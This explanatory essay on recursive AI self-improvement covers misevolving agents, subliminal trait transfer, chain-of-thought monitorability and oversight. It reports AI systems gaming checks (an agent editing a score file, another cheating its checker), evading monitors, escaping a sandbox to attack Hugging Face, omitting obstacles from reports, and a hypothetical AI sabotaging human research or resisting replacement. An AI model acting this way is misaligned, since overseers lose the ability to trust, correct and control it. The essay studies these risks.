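Shao and colleagues tested for unwanted changes of this kind in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). They used "misevolution" to mean that an agent becomes less safe as it improves itself, though nobody intended it. They studied agents that improved in four ways: training their own model on tasks they had generated, building up a memory of past work, writing and reusing tools, and rearranging the steps of their workflow.

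One of the larger changes came from memory alone, with no change to the model's weights. A coding agent that used a version of Qwen refused about 99% of harmful requests at the start, but only about 54% after it had collected records of its own earlier work. In another test, a customer-service agent's memory linked refunds with high ratings, and the agent began offering refunds that customers hadn't asked for.

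Changes to the workflow had a similar effect. After a program rearranged an agent's steps to make it better at ordinary coding, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from about 46% to 6%. In the tests of tools, agents behaved unsafely about two-thirds of the time. They typically wrote a tool for one job and reused it where it was dangerous. For example, a tool that shares files through a public link is fine for a poster but would expose medical records.

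These experiments show that a system can lose a safety property while it gets better at its task, and that freezing the weights doesn't prevent this. It is less clear that the agents' aims changed. A refusal is a learned habit, and a long record of successful coding may just make an agent more likely to keep coding. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as a reference restored some of its refusals, which suggests that at least part of the change was a shallow change in habit. The study also followed single agents, not a series in which each generation built the next.

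### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In another set of experiments from 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues trained one model on another's output to study what they called "subliminal learning". They gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a liking for owls, then had it write lists of numbers. They threw away anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining examples.

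The lists didn't mention owls or any other animal. But when the researchers asked the student for its favourite animal, its answer was "owl" more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% before the training. The effect also appeared with other animals, and when the teacher generated code instead of numbers.

The researchers then used a teacher whose training to write insecure code had also led it to give hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, before training the student. The student still gave hostile or harmful answers about 10% of the time, while students of normal teachers almost never did.

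The likely explanation is that training shifts many weights slightly, which affects everything the model writes, including its choice of numbers. A student that starts with the same weights can copy those choices most easily by making the same shift. The researchers proved a simple version of this. If teacher and student start out identical, a small enough step of training on the teacher's output can't move the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer, whatever the output is about.

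This explains why the effect usually disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. It did occur between two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers believed had started from the same weights. In a follow-up, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the effect to a few places in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different words or numbers. They also found that rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress the effect.

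The experiments come close to directly testing whether flaws pass from one AI system to the next. They show that a company can't rely on reading the training data to find out what a model will learn from it. The risk is greatest when a company uses a model's output to fine-tune another version from the same starting point. A successor with a new design and newly initialised weights should be much less likely to pick up flaws that can't be seen in the data, though it could still learn a flaw that is visible there.

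### The arithmetic of inheritance

Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of passing on some desirable property, such as honesty towards the developers. The chance that the property survives twenty generations is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Now suppose the developers test each new model, catch four out of five failures and repair them. Only one failure in five gets through, so the chance of losing the property falls from 5% to 1% per generation, and

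0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If they discard the failed model and train another, the answer is 81%, because the replacement can also fail. The number of generations matters as much as the quality of the test:

| Chance of keeping the property each time | After 5 generations | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

This is one reason some theorists wanted proofs. If a system rewrote itself a billion times, a 95% chance of keeping its goals throughout would require a failure rate of about one in 20 billion per rewrite. Ordinary testing could never establish a rate that low. For a company that releases a few models a year, 99% would be a good deal safer than 95%.

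The calculation assumes that each generation's success or failure is independent of the others, which may not be true. Suppose the 5% represents doubt about whether the training method works, and the method either works every time or fails every time. Then the chance of success after twenty generations is still 95%.

The calculation also assumes that a lost property never returns. An accidental flaw might disappear later, particularly if developers notice it in use. If each generation had a 50% chance of removing a flaw it inherited, about 91% of models would be sound in the long run.

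Deliberate corruption would make both numbers worse. A test that catches 80% of accidental failures may catch almost none that an AI has designed to pass it, and the cheating agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments got past its check without planning to. An AI that wanted its successors to share its aims would also try to preserve the flaw, so later generations would be unlikely to lose it by chance. If the AI also helped write the next set of tests, a single undetected failure could decide the outcome for every later generation.

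Even if deliberate corruption is unlikely, nobody can apply a success rate measured on honest mistakes to an AI that is trying to get past the test.

### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

If people have good reason to fear a more capable AI whose goals they can't control, an AI might have the same reason to fear an improved version of itself. Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AI systems able to improve themselves would therefore decline to. He writes of AI systems' fears and reasons but says that readers can take these as metaphors. His argument requires only that the systems act as if they had them.

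His first premise is that aligning a more capable AI is about as hard for an AI as for people. He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The steel collector starts to dismantle the hardware its maker runs on, and defends itself when its maker tries to stop it.

The first AI could copy its own goal into the second, but this may not help. If the first AI's goal is to maximise the number of clips that it makes itself, the second will aim to maximise the number it makes, and the two will compete for metal. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training rewards a system for what it does itself, not for what happens elsewhere in the world.

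Even if the two systems shared one reward signal, they could end up with different aims, because training may teach a system to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI kept collecting keys it didn't need. Similarly, the first AI might have learned to value bending metal into clips, while a better one trained on the same reward found that casting them was faster. The first AI would then regard its successor as wasting the metal.

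To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its real goals in its weights and transfer them. Human researchers can't do this for any large model, and Salib sees no reason it would be much easier for the model.

The second premise is that an AI might acquire three abilities in any order: improving itself, recognising that an improved version could be a threat, and aligning an improved version with its own goals.

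| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Salib's danger level |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the risk, then the other two in either order | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Improve, recognise the risk, align | Improves, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise the risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

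Salib thinks AI will gain the relevant abilities in order of difficulty. Most people can follow a film about a dangerous robot, few can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI should therefore recognise the risk before it can do much about it. He predicts that progress will level off at about human level, "at least if AIs have their way", which would give people time to solve alignment before AI systems do.

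If alignment turned out to be the easiest of the three, an AI could improve itself immediately. But Salib thinks this would be good news overall, since people would probably solve such an easy problem too.

His third premise is that AI systems could keep one another from improving themselves. Each might prefer not to improve but do it anyway for fear that a rival would go first. He suggests that AI systems could handle this better than people do by showing one another their code or, if they are identical copies, by predicting one another's choices. There might also be only a few of them at first. He adds that they might stop people from building better AI by corrupting data, planting bugs or producing misleading results.

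Salib presents this last possibility as a way AI might save people from themselves. But a laboratory whose models secretly sabotaged its research would have lost control of them. An AI that refused to be improved because its goals might change would probably also refuse to let people correct those goals, like the realistic agent.

### Why it might go ahead anyway

An AI that wouldn't choose to improve itself may still do so because its developers order it to. Companies assign a model the work of building its successor whether or not it wants one, and if it refused, they could train it further or use another model. Salib's definition of self-improvement excludes AI systems that people use as tools, because he is answering the classic picture of an AI that improves itself for its own purposes. He also accepts that people might push AI past human level without its cooperation. His argument may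 therefore be correct but have little bearing on a laboratory where people give the orders.

Current models show no general reluctance to build new models. As an ordinary user, Conitzer made a single general request for an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did. When he asked for improvements, it tried and tested several. The new model was far weaker than the one that made it, so this was a weak test of whether an AI would build something that threatened it. But by Anthropic's own count, Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's AI research work, and some of that work goes into more capable successors.

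The abilities also seem to be arriving in roughly the order Salib predicted. GPT-4 could explain the risk in 2024, when he thought it was not yet very good at machine-learning research. Newer models do a good deal of that research and nobody has solved alignment, but the refusal he expected next has not followed.

A likely reason is that an AI can understand that a successor might not share its goals without caring whether those goals survive. It may pursue only its current task, and if that task is to build a better model, building one achieves its goal. Or it may care about what its developers want and welcome a replacement that serves them better. Salib's argument applies to systems with goals of their own that extend beyond the current task, and we don't yet know whether current training produces such systems. An absence of refusals doesn't settle the question, because a model that wanted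 to avoid replacement might do poor work instead of openly refusing.

An AI that did care might find ways to improve with little risk to its goals. Several readers raised this when Salib posted a shorter version on the Alignment Forum. The AI could buy faster chips, build a better model of the world, or train narrow systems as tools. It could make copies of itself that couldn't copy themselves and were deleted after each task. Or it could change itself in small steps, test each one, and restore a backup if something went wrong.

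Salib agreed that some improvements are less risky than others, but he doubted that the safer ones would bring the largest gains in ability. He also said that a version whose goals had changed would not want to restore a backup. This is a good answer if the new version is in charge, but the old version could keep control and run the new one in isolation until it had passed its tests. Developers try to do much the same. In both cases, a new version that understood the test might behave well only until it was over.

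An AI might have reason to improve itself even at the risk of changing its goal. Suppose an AI expects to make 100 paper clips as it is. An improved version would make 1,000 if it kept the same goal and none if it didn't. By the AI's own standard, improving is worthwhile if the goal has more than a 10% chance of surviving. If the AI could solve alignment first, waiting would usually be better. But if its developers were about to replace it anyway, it would lose little by taking the risk.

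Rivals might also force an AI to rewrite itself. Salib notes that the situation may be more like a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by going ahead whatever the other does. Suppose an AI values the outcome at 10 if both hold back, 6 if only it goes ahead, 3 if both go ahead, and 0 if only its rival does. If its rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and going ahead is worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above about 43%.

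Salib suggests that AI systems might reach that level of trust by reading one another's code. But code would reveal little if the goals lay in billions of weights that nobody could interpret, a difficulty Salib mentions. The same difficulty is supposed to make the AI systems cautious. If they could read one another's goals well enough to trust each other, they might also be able to read a successor's goals, and would then have less reason to hold back.

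An AI might one day refuse to build its successor for the reasons Salib gives, but these replies make that too uncertain to rely on as a safeguard. They also suggest that such a refusal wouldn't be very comforting, because the systems most likely to refuse are those with their own goals to protect.

### Using AI to solve the problem

The same abilities that let AI improve AI could also help people keep its aims under control. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on what it calls automated alignment researchers, AI agents that work on alignment problems. Their work is evidence that recursive self-improvement, in the inclusive sense, can speed up safety research as well as make models more capable.

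The inheritance arithmetic can be used to estimate roughly how much this could help. If better tests caught 95% of failures instead of 80%, the chance of losing a property would fall from 1% to 0.25% per generation. The property would then have a 95% chance of surviving twenty generations, up from 82%. If AI also made development twice as fast, there would be forty generations in the same time, and the chance of survival would be about 90%, so in this example the better tests would more than make up for the faster pace.

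As in other research, AI is likely to help most where people can score the results, for example when detecting a flaw that researchers have planted in a model. When nobody has imagined a flaw, researchers have no answer to check against. Conitzer notes that leading models have failed in several new ways in the past two years, and he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated these failures.

Conitzer says that relying on automated alignment research would be a "Hail Mary" if recursive self-improvement really took off, though he thinks it is better than nothing. He also has the impression that the method's most enthusiastic supporters don't feel at all ready for recursive self-improvement today. One problem is that the AI doing the safety research may be a copy of the model it is supposed to check. If both have the same flaw, whatever caused it may also make the checker miss it. A company could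 reduce this risk by using a checker from a different base model, or by planting known flaws and counting how many the checker finds.

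## Could people still understand a system that AI had built?

Nobody can read a large neural network's weights and explain why it gives a particular answer, even if people wrote every line of its training code. An AI-built system would be hard to understand partly for the same reason. But people who build a network usually know a good deal about how they made it, including what data it learned from, what the training code does and which experiments led them to change the design. If AI systems built their own successors, people might not have even that knowledge.

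People could lose the ability to understand AI-built systems in four ways. AI might produce more code and experiments than people can review, or find designs by search without explaining why they work. It might also stop reasoning in text that people can read, or only other AI systems might check its work.

### More work than people can review

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before anyone merges it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, they were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests per active developer as in early 2025. AI may account for only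 part of this increase, and the researchers' cautious estimate is that it raised the number by a factor of 1.46.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. If the earlier shares still held in early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number that people commented on also rose, by about two-thirds, so reviewers were doing more but couldn't keep up.

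The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed about the same. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would have had to undo a lot of code that obviously broke the product. But developers can only undo faults that somebody notices. In AI research, an error in the code that filters training data might never crash anything and just produce a slightly different model. He et al. point out that revert rates can also miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Nor do the rates measure understanding, since a program can work perfectly even when nobody at the company understands it.

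People may also be paying less attention to code in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared the first quarter of 2024 with the second quarter of 2026. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the others. The drop suggests that people are reading less carefully, but it doesn't prove it, because there could be harmless causes, such as AI writing longer code or an AI reviewer catching the simple mistakes first.

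Reviewers don't seem to scrutinize AI-written code less than code written by people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments, on average, than those written by people. At the software company, AI-written pull requests got about 9% more human comments than comparable ones by the same developer. The shortage of attention seems to affect all code.

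There are no comparable figures from inside the leading AI companies, but some of their staff have described how they work. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher said that staff had little choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read another copy's code, which people had still been reading themselves a generation or so earlier. These are remarks by individuals, and other teams may be more careful.

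A company that hires too many engineers can also overwhelm its reviewers. But at least one person has usually thought about each piece of code that people write, whereas the reviewer may be the only person who had a chance to understand code that AI wrote.

### Designs that come without reasons

An engineer usually has a reason for changing a design, even if it turns out to be wrong, whereas an automated search can keep a change simply because the new version scores better. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to configure a chip so that it could tell two tones apart. The circuit worked, but it needed some components that had no ordinary connection to the rest of it. It apparently relied on physical quirks of that particular chip.

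The AI systems that have improved their own scaffolds mostly found changes that any programmer could follow, such as a better way to edit files. A language model proposes changes in ordinary code and can describe them in words, so its search tends to produce more readable results than Thompson's did. Its explanation of why a change helps may still be wrong. The first version of the Amazon experiment on training recipes was harder to understand, because nobody could tell which of the agents' changes had helped.

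Researchers can try to explain why a design works by removing its changes one at a time. For a design with 20 changes, this takes 20 training runs. But a change may help only when combined with certain others, and there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. A laboratory could test some of these on small models, but it could not afford many full-sized runs.

Human researchers in machine learning already keep methods that work before anyone can explain them. An AI that improves itself could make this problem worse by adding unexplained changes faster than people can investigate them, and by choosing each change to suit the unexplained ones before it. There is little direct evidence of this yet, because no published experiment has let AI redesign large models over many generations.

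### Reasoning that moves out of the text

When a model works on a hard problem, it usually writes out a chain of thought before its answer. This text is informative because of how a Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, calculates. To produce each word, a Transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers in one direction, so a network with 100 layers can carry out at most 100 layers' worth of consecutive steps before it has to write something. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can feed that result back in at the first layer and continue.

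*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that on sufficiently hard tasks, some of a model's reasoning has to pass through its chain of thought, the text it writes as it works through a problem. People can normally read this text because the model learned to write from human language. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. In tests where models cheated, their chains of thought sometimes contained phrases such as "Let's hack", so a second program that read the text could flag the attempt.

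A model might do the suspicious part of its reasoning internally and write only the harmless part in its chain of thought, and some harmful actions don't require much reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore regard chain-of-thought monitoring as one layer of protection among several.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability", a 2025 paper with about 40 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warned that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep that reasoning readable, so it might drift away from ordinary language. If developers instead reward reasoning that looks acceptable, it might stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions. Even training aimed only at how final answers look may change the reasoning, because the same weights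 produce both. New network designs might also let models reason at length without writing any of it down.

An automated search for better models could easily choose a design whose reasoning people can't read. Suppose one design reasons in readable text and scores 80% on a set of problems, while another scores 82% but its reasoning isn't readable. A loop that keeps whichever scores higher will keep the second. A human team under pressure to win might do the same. Either could avoid this by counting readability as part of the score. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that could help: legibility, or whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, or whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

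In September 2026, fourteen months after the warning, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could better control what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. The model's detailed documentation calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra evaded monitoring in some of the tests that instructed it to do so.

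Those tests do not show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that it concealed messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The company also says Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of better alignment if the monitors have less to read. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

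Part of the concern was about Astra's architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing a word. The experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think the technique made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

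### When AI judges AI

If people can't read all the code or follow all the reasoning, they may ask another AI system to do it. Some work, such as a formal proof that a program can verify, is much easier to check than to do. But judging whether a new training method is safe may require almost as much knowledge as the system that proposed it has.

Even a fairly good judge becomes less useful as research gets harder and real improvements become rarer. Suppose a judge accepts every good proposal and wrongly accepts 5% of the bad ones. If ten proposals in a hundred are good, it accepts those ten and four or five bad ones, so nearly a third of what it accepts is bad. If only one in a hundred is good, the same judge accepts that one and about five bad ones, so more than four-fifths of what it accepts is bad. That share will be even higher if the system making the proposals learns from the judge's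 decisions which mistakes get through.

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a way to study how people might supervise an AI more capable than themselves. They had a weak model label training examples, mistakes included, and trained a stronger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the stronger one recovered:

(score after training on weak labels − weak model's score) / (score after training on correct labels − weak model's score)

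For example, a weak model might score 60%, and a strong model might score 90% when trained on correct labels. If the strong model scores 84% when trained on the weak model's labels instead, it has recovered 80% of the gap.

The stronger models usually did better than their supervisors. When a roughly GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the training encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers where they conflicted with its supervisor's labels. GPT-4 then performed close to GPT-3.5's level on ordinary language tasks. The methods worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

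A likely explanation is that GPT-4 could already do the language tasks and only needed the labels to learn what was wanted. It didn't copy all the supervisor's mistakes because many followed no simple pattern. People may make more consistent mistakes, such as approving any argument that sounds technical, and a strong model could learn to imitate or exploit those. The researchers could also measure success against correct answers, which they wouldn't have if an AI surpassed everyone at a task that nobody could check.

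Later experiments have had mixed results. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones. The debates helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, but on other tasks, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer without one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test in which some agents pursued a second task alongside their assigned one, while another model reviewed their actions. How often the reviewer detected the second task depended on how strong it was compared with the agent.

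Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people control a system with limited supervision, even when it may be better than they are at the task. Bodkin and colleagues found progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. Companies do use AI reviewers and monitors, but that doesn't show that a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one.

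People would face this problem with any system that surpassed them, even one they had built without AI. Self-improvement makes the problem worse when the system that passes the judge's test then helps build the next judge.

### Can AI help people understand it?

AI could also make its work easier to understand. People could ask it to document its code, run the experiments needed to explain a design, or find a simpler version that works nearly as well. A company might have hundreds of agents investigating why a change helped, which no human team would have time to do.

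But an explanation can be convincing and wrong, so a company would have to check whether it helps people predict what the system will do, not whether they like it. Relying on AI may also weaken people's understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well.

Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for detecting some of the concepts that a model uses without writing them down. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they find the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later. They can then check which patterns are active at any moment.

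Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test of whether these patterns affect the model's answer. The question was how many legs an animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

The method has also detected misconduct. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead. The pattern for "manipulation" was active as it typed the false numbers. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in an artificial scenario that might have led it to blackmail someone. When the researchers switched off patterns such as "fake" and "fictional", it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour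 may therefore have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested, which its written answers alone would not have revealed.

This could replace some, but not all, of what developers lose when reasoning moves out of the text. The patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the method can identify only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary. Anthropic also published independent reviews, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One reviewer, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on language-model interpretability, reproduced the central findings on an openly available model. He expects the method to help suggest what to investigate, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He adds that it finds the concepts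 a model is using but reveals little about how the model computes them.

### Are written records easier to check than intuition?

An experienced researcher may choose an experiment on a hunch they can't explain. An AI agent doing the same work can leave a record of every file it read, command it ran and result it got. Someone else can use that record to retrace the work, though it may not show why the model chose the experiment. In this respect, AI research could be easier to audit than human research.

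People would struggle to read all the records that AI agents produced. A thousand agents that each wrote 50,000 words a day would produce 50 million words daily. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours would get through 120,000, so the company would need more than 400 full-time readers. AI could summarise the records, but then people would depend on the summaries. Outsiders would also see only what the company chose to show them, as with the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

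Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent experts would pick a piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain it without using AI. Together, the staff would have to understand the design, the code and the research process, but nobody would have to explain why a network's weights produce a particular behaviour. This seems a reasonable standard, since no single engineer understands the whole of a modern airliner, although somebody understands each important part.

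If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. Sampling is much worse at finding rare problems. If one project in 10,000 contained a dangerous flaw, about 7,000 random audits would give only an even chance of picking a flawed project. Even then, the staff might explain the project well without having noticed the flaw. No company has yet tried the method.

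Whether people could understand such systems would also depend on how quickly the systems changed. Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, and published ten months later, when Anthropic already had newer models. That delay doesn't matter much if researchers can use the same method on each new model, and Nanda thinks the method takes little enough compute to use on even the largest ones. But the method works because the concepts inside these networks correspond roughly to words, and a new architecture might not share that property. A company whose AI kept changing the architecture might have to develop new tools each time, and the next change might make those tools useless before researchers had finished their work.

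## How much would people still decide, and what limits have been set?

People can keep control of a system they only partly understand if they choose what it works on, judge the results and can stop it. People at the leading AI companies still do most of this. But people can be "in charge" to very different degrees. Someone who approves a list of experiments once a month has far less control than someone who designs each one. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want any account of autonomous self-improvement to specify how much people are involved, and at which points.

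### Who decides what today

Building a model involves at least six kinds of decision.

| Decision | Who makes it now | What AI contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Research goals | Company leaders and researchers | Suggestions |
| Computing budget | Company leaders | Agents use more and more of it |
| Which experiments to run | Mostly researchers | Proposals, and many small choices within each experiment |
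| What counts as success | People choose the measures | AI grades some of the results |
| Training | People approve the large runs | Agents write code, and launch and monitor runs |
| Release | Company leaders | Help with testing |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a follow-up to the September post of the same name, estimates that the company's agents could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to the work.

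How long people remain central depends on how reliable AI agents become. Suppose a project consists of ten consecutive tasks, and an agent completes each one 46% of the time. It would finish the whole project without help about once in 2,400 attempts. If it completed each task 95% of the time, it would finish the project about 60% of the time. Real agents can retry a failed task, so the one-in-2,400 figure is too pessimistic. Even so, people might be needed on nearly every project for years, then on few soon afterwards.

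Researchers already depend on their agents. OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of the team's members. A team that values its agents this highly would find it hard to stop using them, even with good reason to worry about them.

People could also keep the first decision in the table and leave most of the others to AI. A company might set the goal in one sentence, such as "train a better model", and let AI choose the experiments, data and tests. Conitzer got his small language model in much the same way.

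### A scale with five levels

On 10 September 2026, Duan and colleagues in China posted a preprint about what it would take to build "the last AI built by humans". The preprint sorts AI systems into five levels by how much of the improvement process they handle themselves. People lead development at the lower levels, according to Live Science. At higher levels, a system increasingly finds its own weaknesses and decides how to deal with them. At the top level, it also improves its method of improving itself.

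Many of the experiments with agents that rewrite their own scaffolds fit on this scale. An agent that makes a change someone else chose belongs near the bottom. The Amazon agent that noticed its internal test was misleading and changed the direction of the search did some of what the higher levels describe. *Hyperagents*, in which a program rewrote the part of itself that proposes changes, comes closest to the top level, though people still chose its tasks and tests.

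A high level doesn't necessarily mean a powerful system. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a loop that improves reusable skills for agents with bodies, such as robots, while the underlying model stays frozen. The paper places this loop at the first three levels and doesn't claim that it reaches the fifth. A toy program could in principle reach the fifth level and be harmless, while a company whose staff still made the main decisions could produce a much more dangerous model. The scale is most useful for identifying which part of the loop a system has taken over. It is less useful for judging the computing budget or the decision to release a model, which matter at least as much for safety.

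Duan and colleagues acknowledge that people may have to check that each round has produced a real gain, and that the process is pointless if developing and testing each new model costs more than the model is worth. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not one of the authors, told Live Science that the preprint describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by people. Anthropic's June essay describes a similar progression. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarises it as one in which people wrote all the code before 2023, then used chatbots, then coding agents, and now have agents that delegate work to other agents. In the final stage, agents would design and train their successors.

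A gradual handover makes it hard to set a limit, because if each step is small and saves time, no particular step looks like the one to refuse.

### Giving control away and having it taken

People can lose control of AI research by delegating one decision after another until they no longer know enough to take any of them back. This can happen even if every AI system obeys them. OpenAI warned of this in a September blog post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. If AI does more of the research, people may struggle to monitor or direct it, and may lose practical control over how AI develops.

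People can also lose control because a system does something they have not permitted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that METR's investigation found about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack. In its August account, METR judged that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the test's scoring program worked, and less by stealing the answers.

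The agents didn't train a better model or try to change themselves, so this was not recursive self-improvement. But research agents work under similar conditions. Companies run many copies at once, let them write and execute code, and judge much of their work with automatic scores. An agent that breaks into another company's systems to learn about the program scoring it might also look for weaknesses in a test of a new training method. The Darwin Gödel Machine's cheating agent did something similar on a much smaller scale when it defeated its checker.

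A company can't assume that most of its research agents would refuse to go along with a few that misbehave. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of joining an attack, about 12 would have joined. When 700 join, their failures are clearly not independent, either because the copies share tendencies or because they influence one another.

Research agents may also have access to things that matter more than another company's servers. In the documentation for its GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI describes two ways such an agent could cause harm, both of which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The agent could corrupt the research that people rely on, for instance by altering test results or producing unsuitable training data. Or it could obtain passwords or a model's weights and start running without permission. Corrupted research might look like ordinary work and go unnoticed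 until it had affected a later model.

The attack led OpenAI to pause much of its model development for two weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. In late September, the company held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI also briefly stopped training its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. These decisions set OpenAI back in its close competition with Anthropic, and they show that people could still stop the work, at least for a few weeks.

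The two kinds of lost control need different remedies. Better isolation and monitoring can stop an agent from going where it shouldn't, but they don't help if a researcher approves everything. Requiring people's approval helps only if they examine what they approve and the agent can't proceed without their approval.

The two can also occur together. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. A researcher who uses such a report to choose the next experiment still makes the decision, but the model's omissions have influenced it.

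### Red lines and thresholds

In March 2024, AI researchers from China and Western countries met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings about extreme risks. They agreed on several red lines. One was that an AI should be unable to make copies of itself or upgrade itself unless people had explicitly approved this and were helping with it. This red line also covered an AI system creating new systems at least as capable as itself.

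This rule is strict because it covers what a system can do as well as what it has done. Its requirement for human assistance would also rule out a fully automated process that people had approved in advance. AI companies don't seem to have broken the rule in developing their models, because people still approve and help with the work. But the statement doesn't specify how much help is enough, and nobody has the power to enforce it.

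OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists self-improvement as one of three kinds of capability that the company tracks, along with cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities, and sets two thresholds for each. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must put sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys the model. A "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well.

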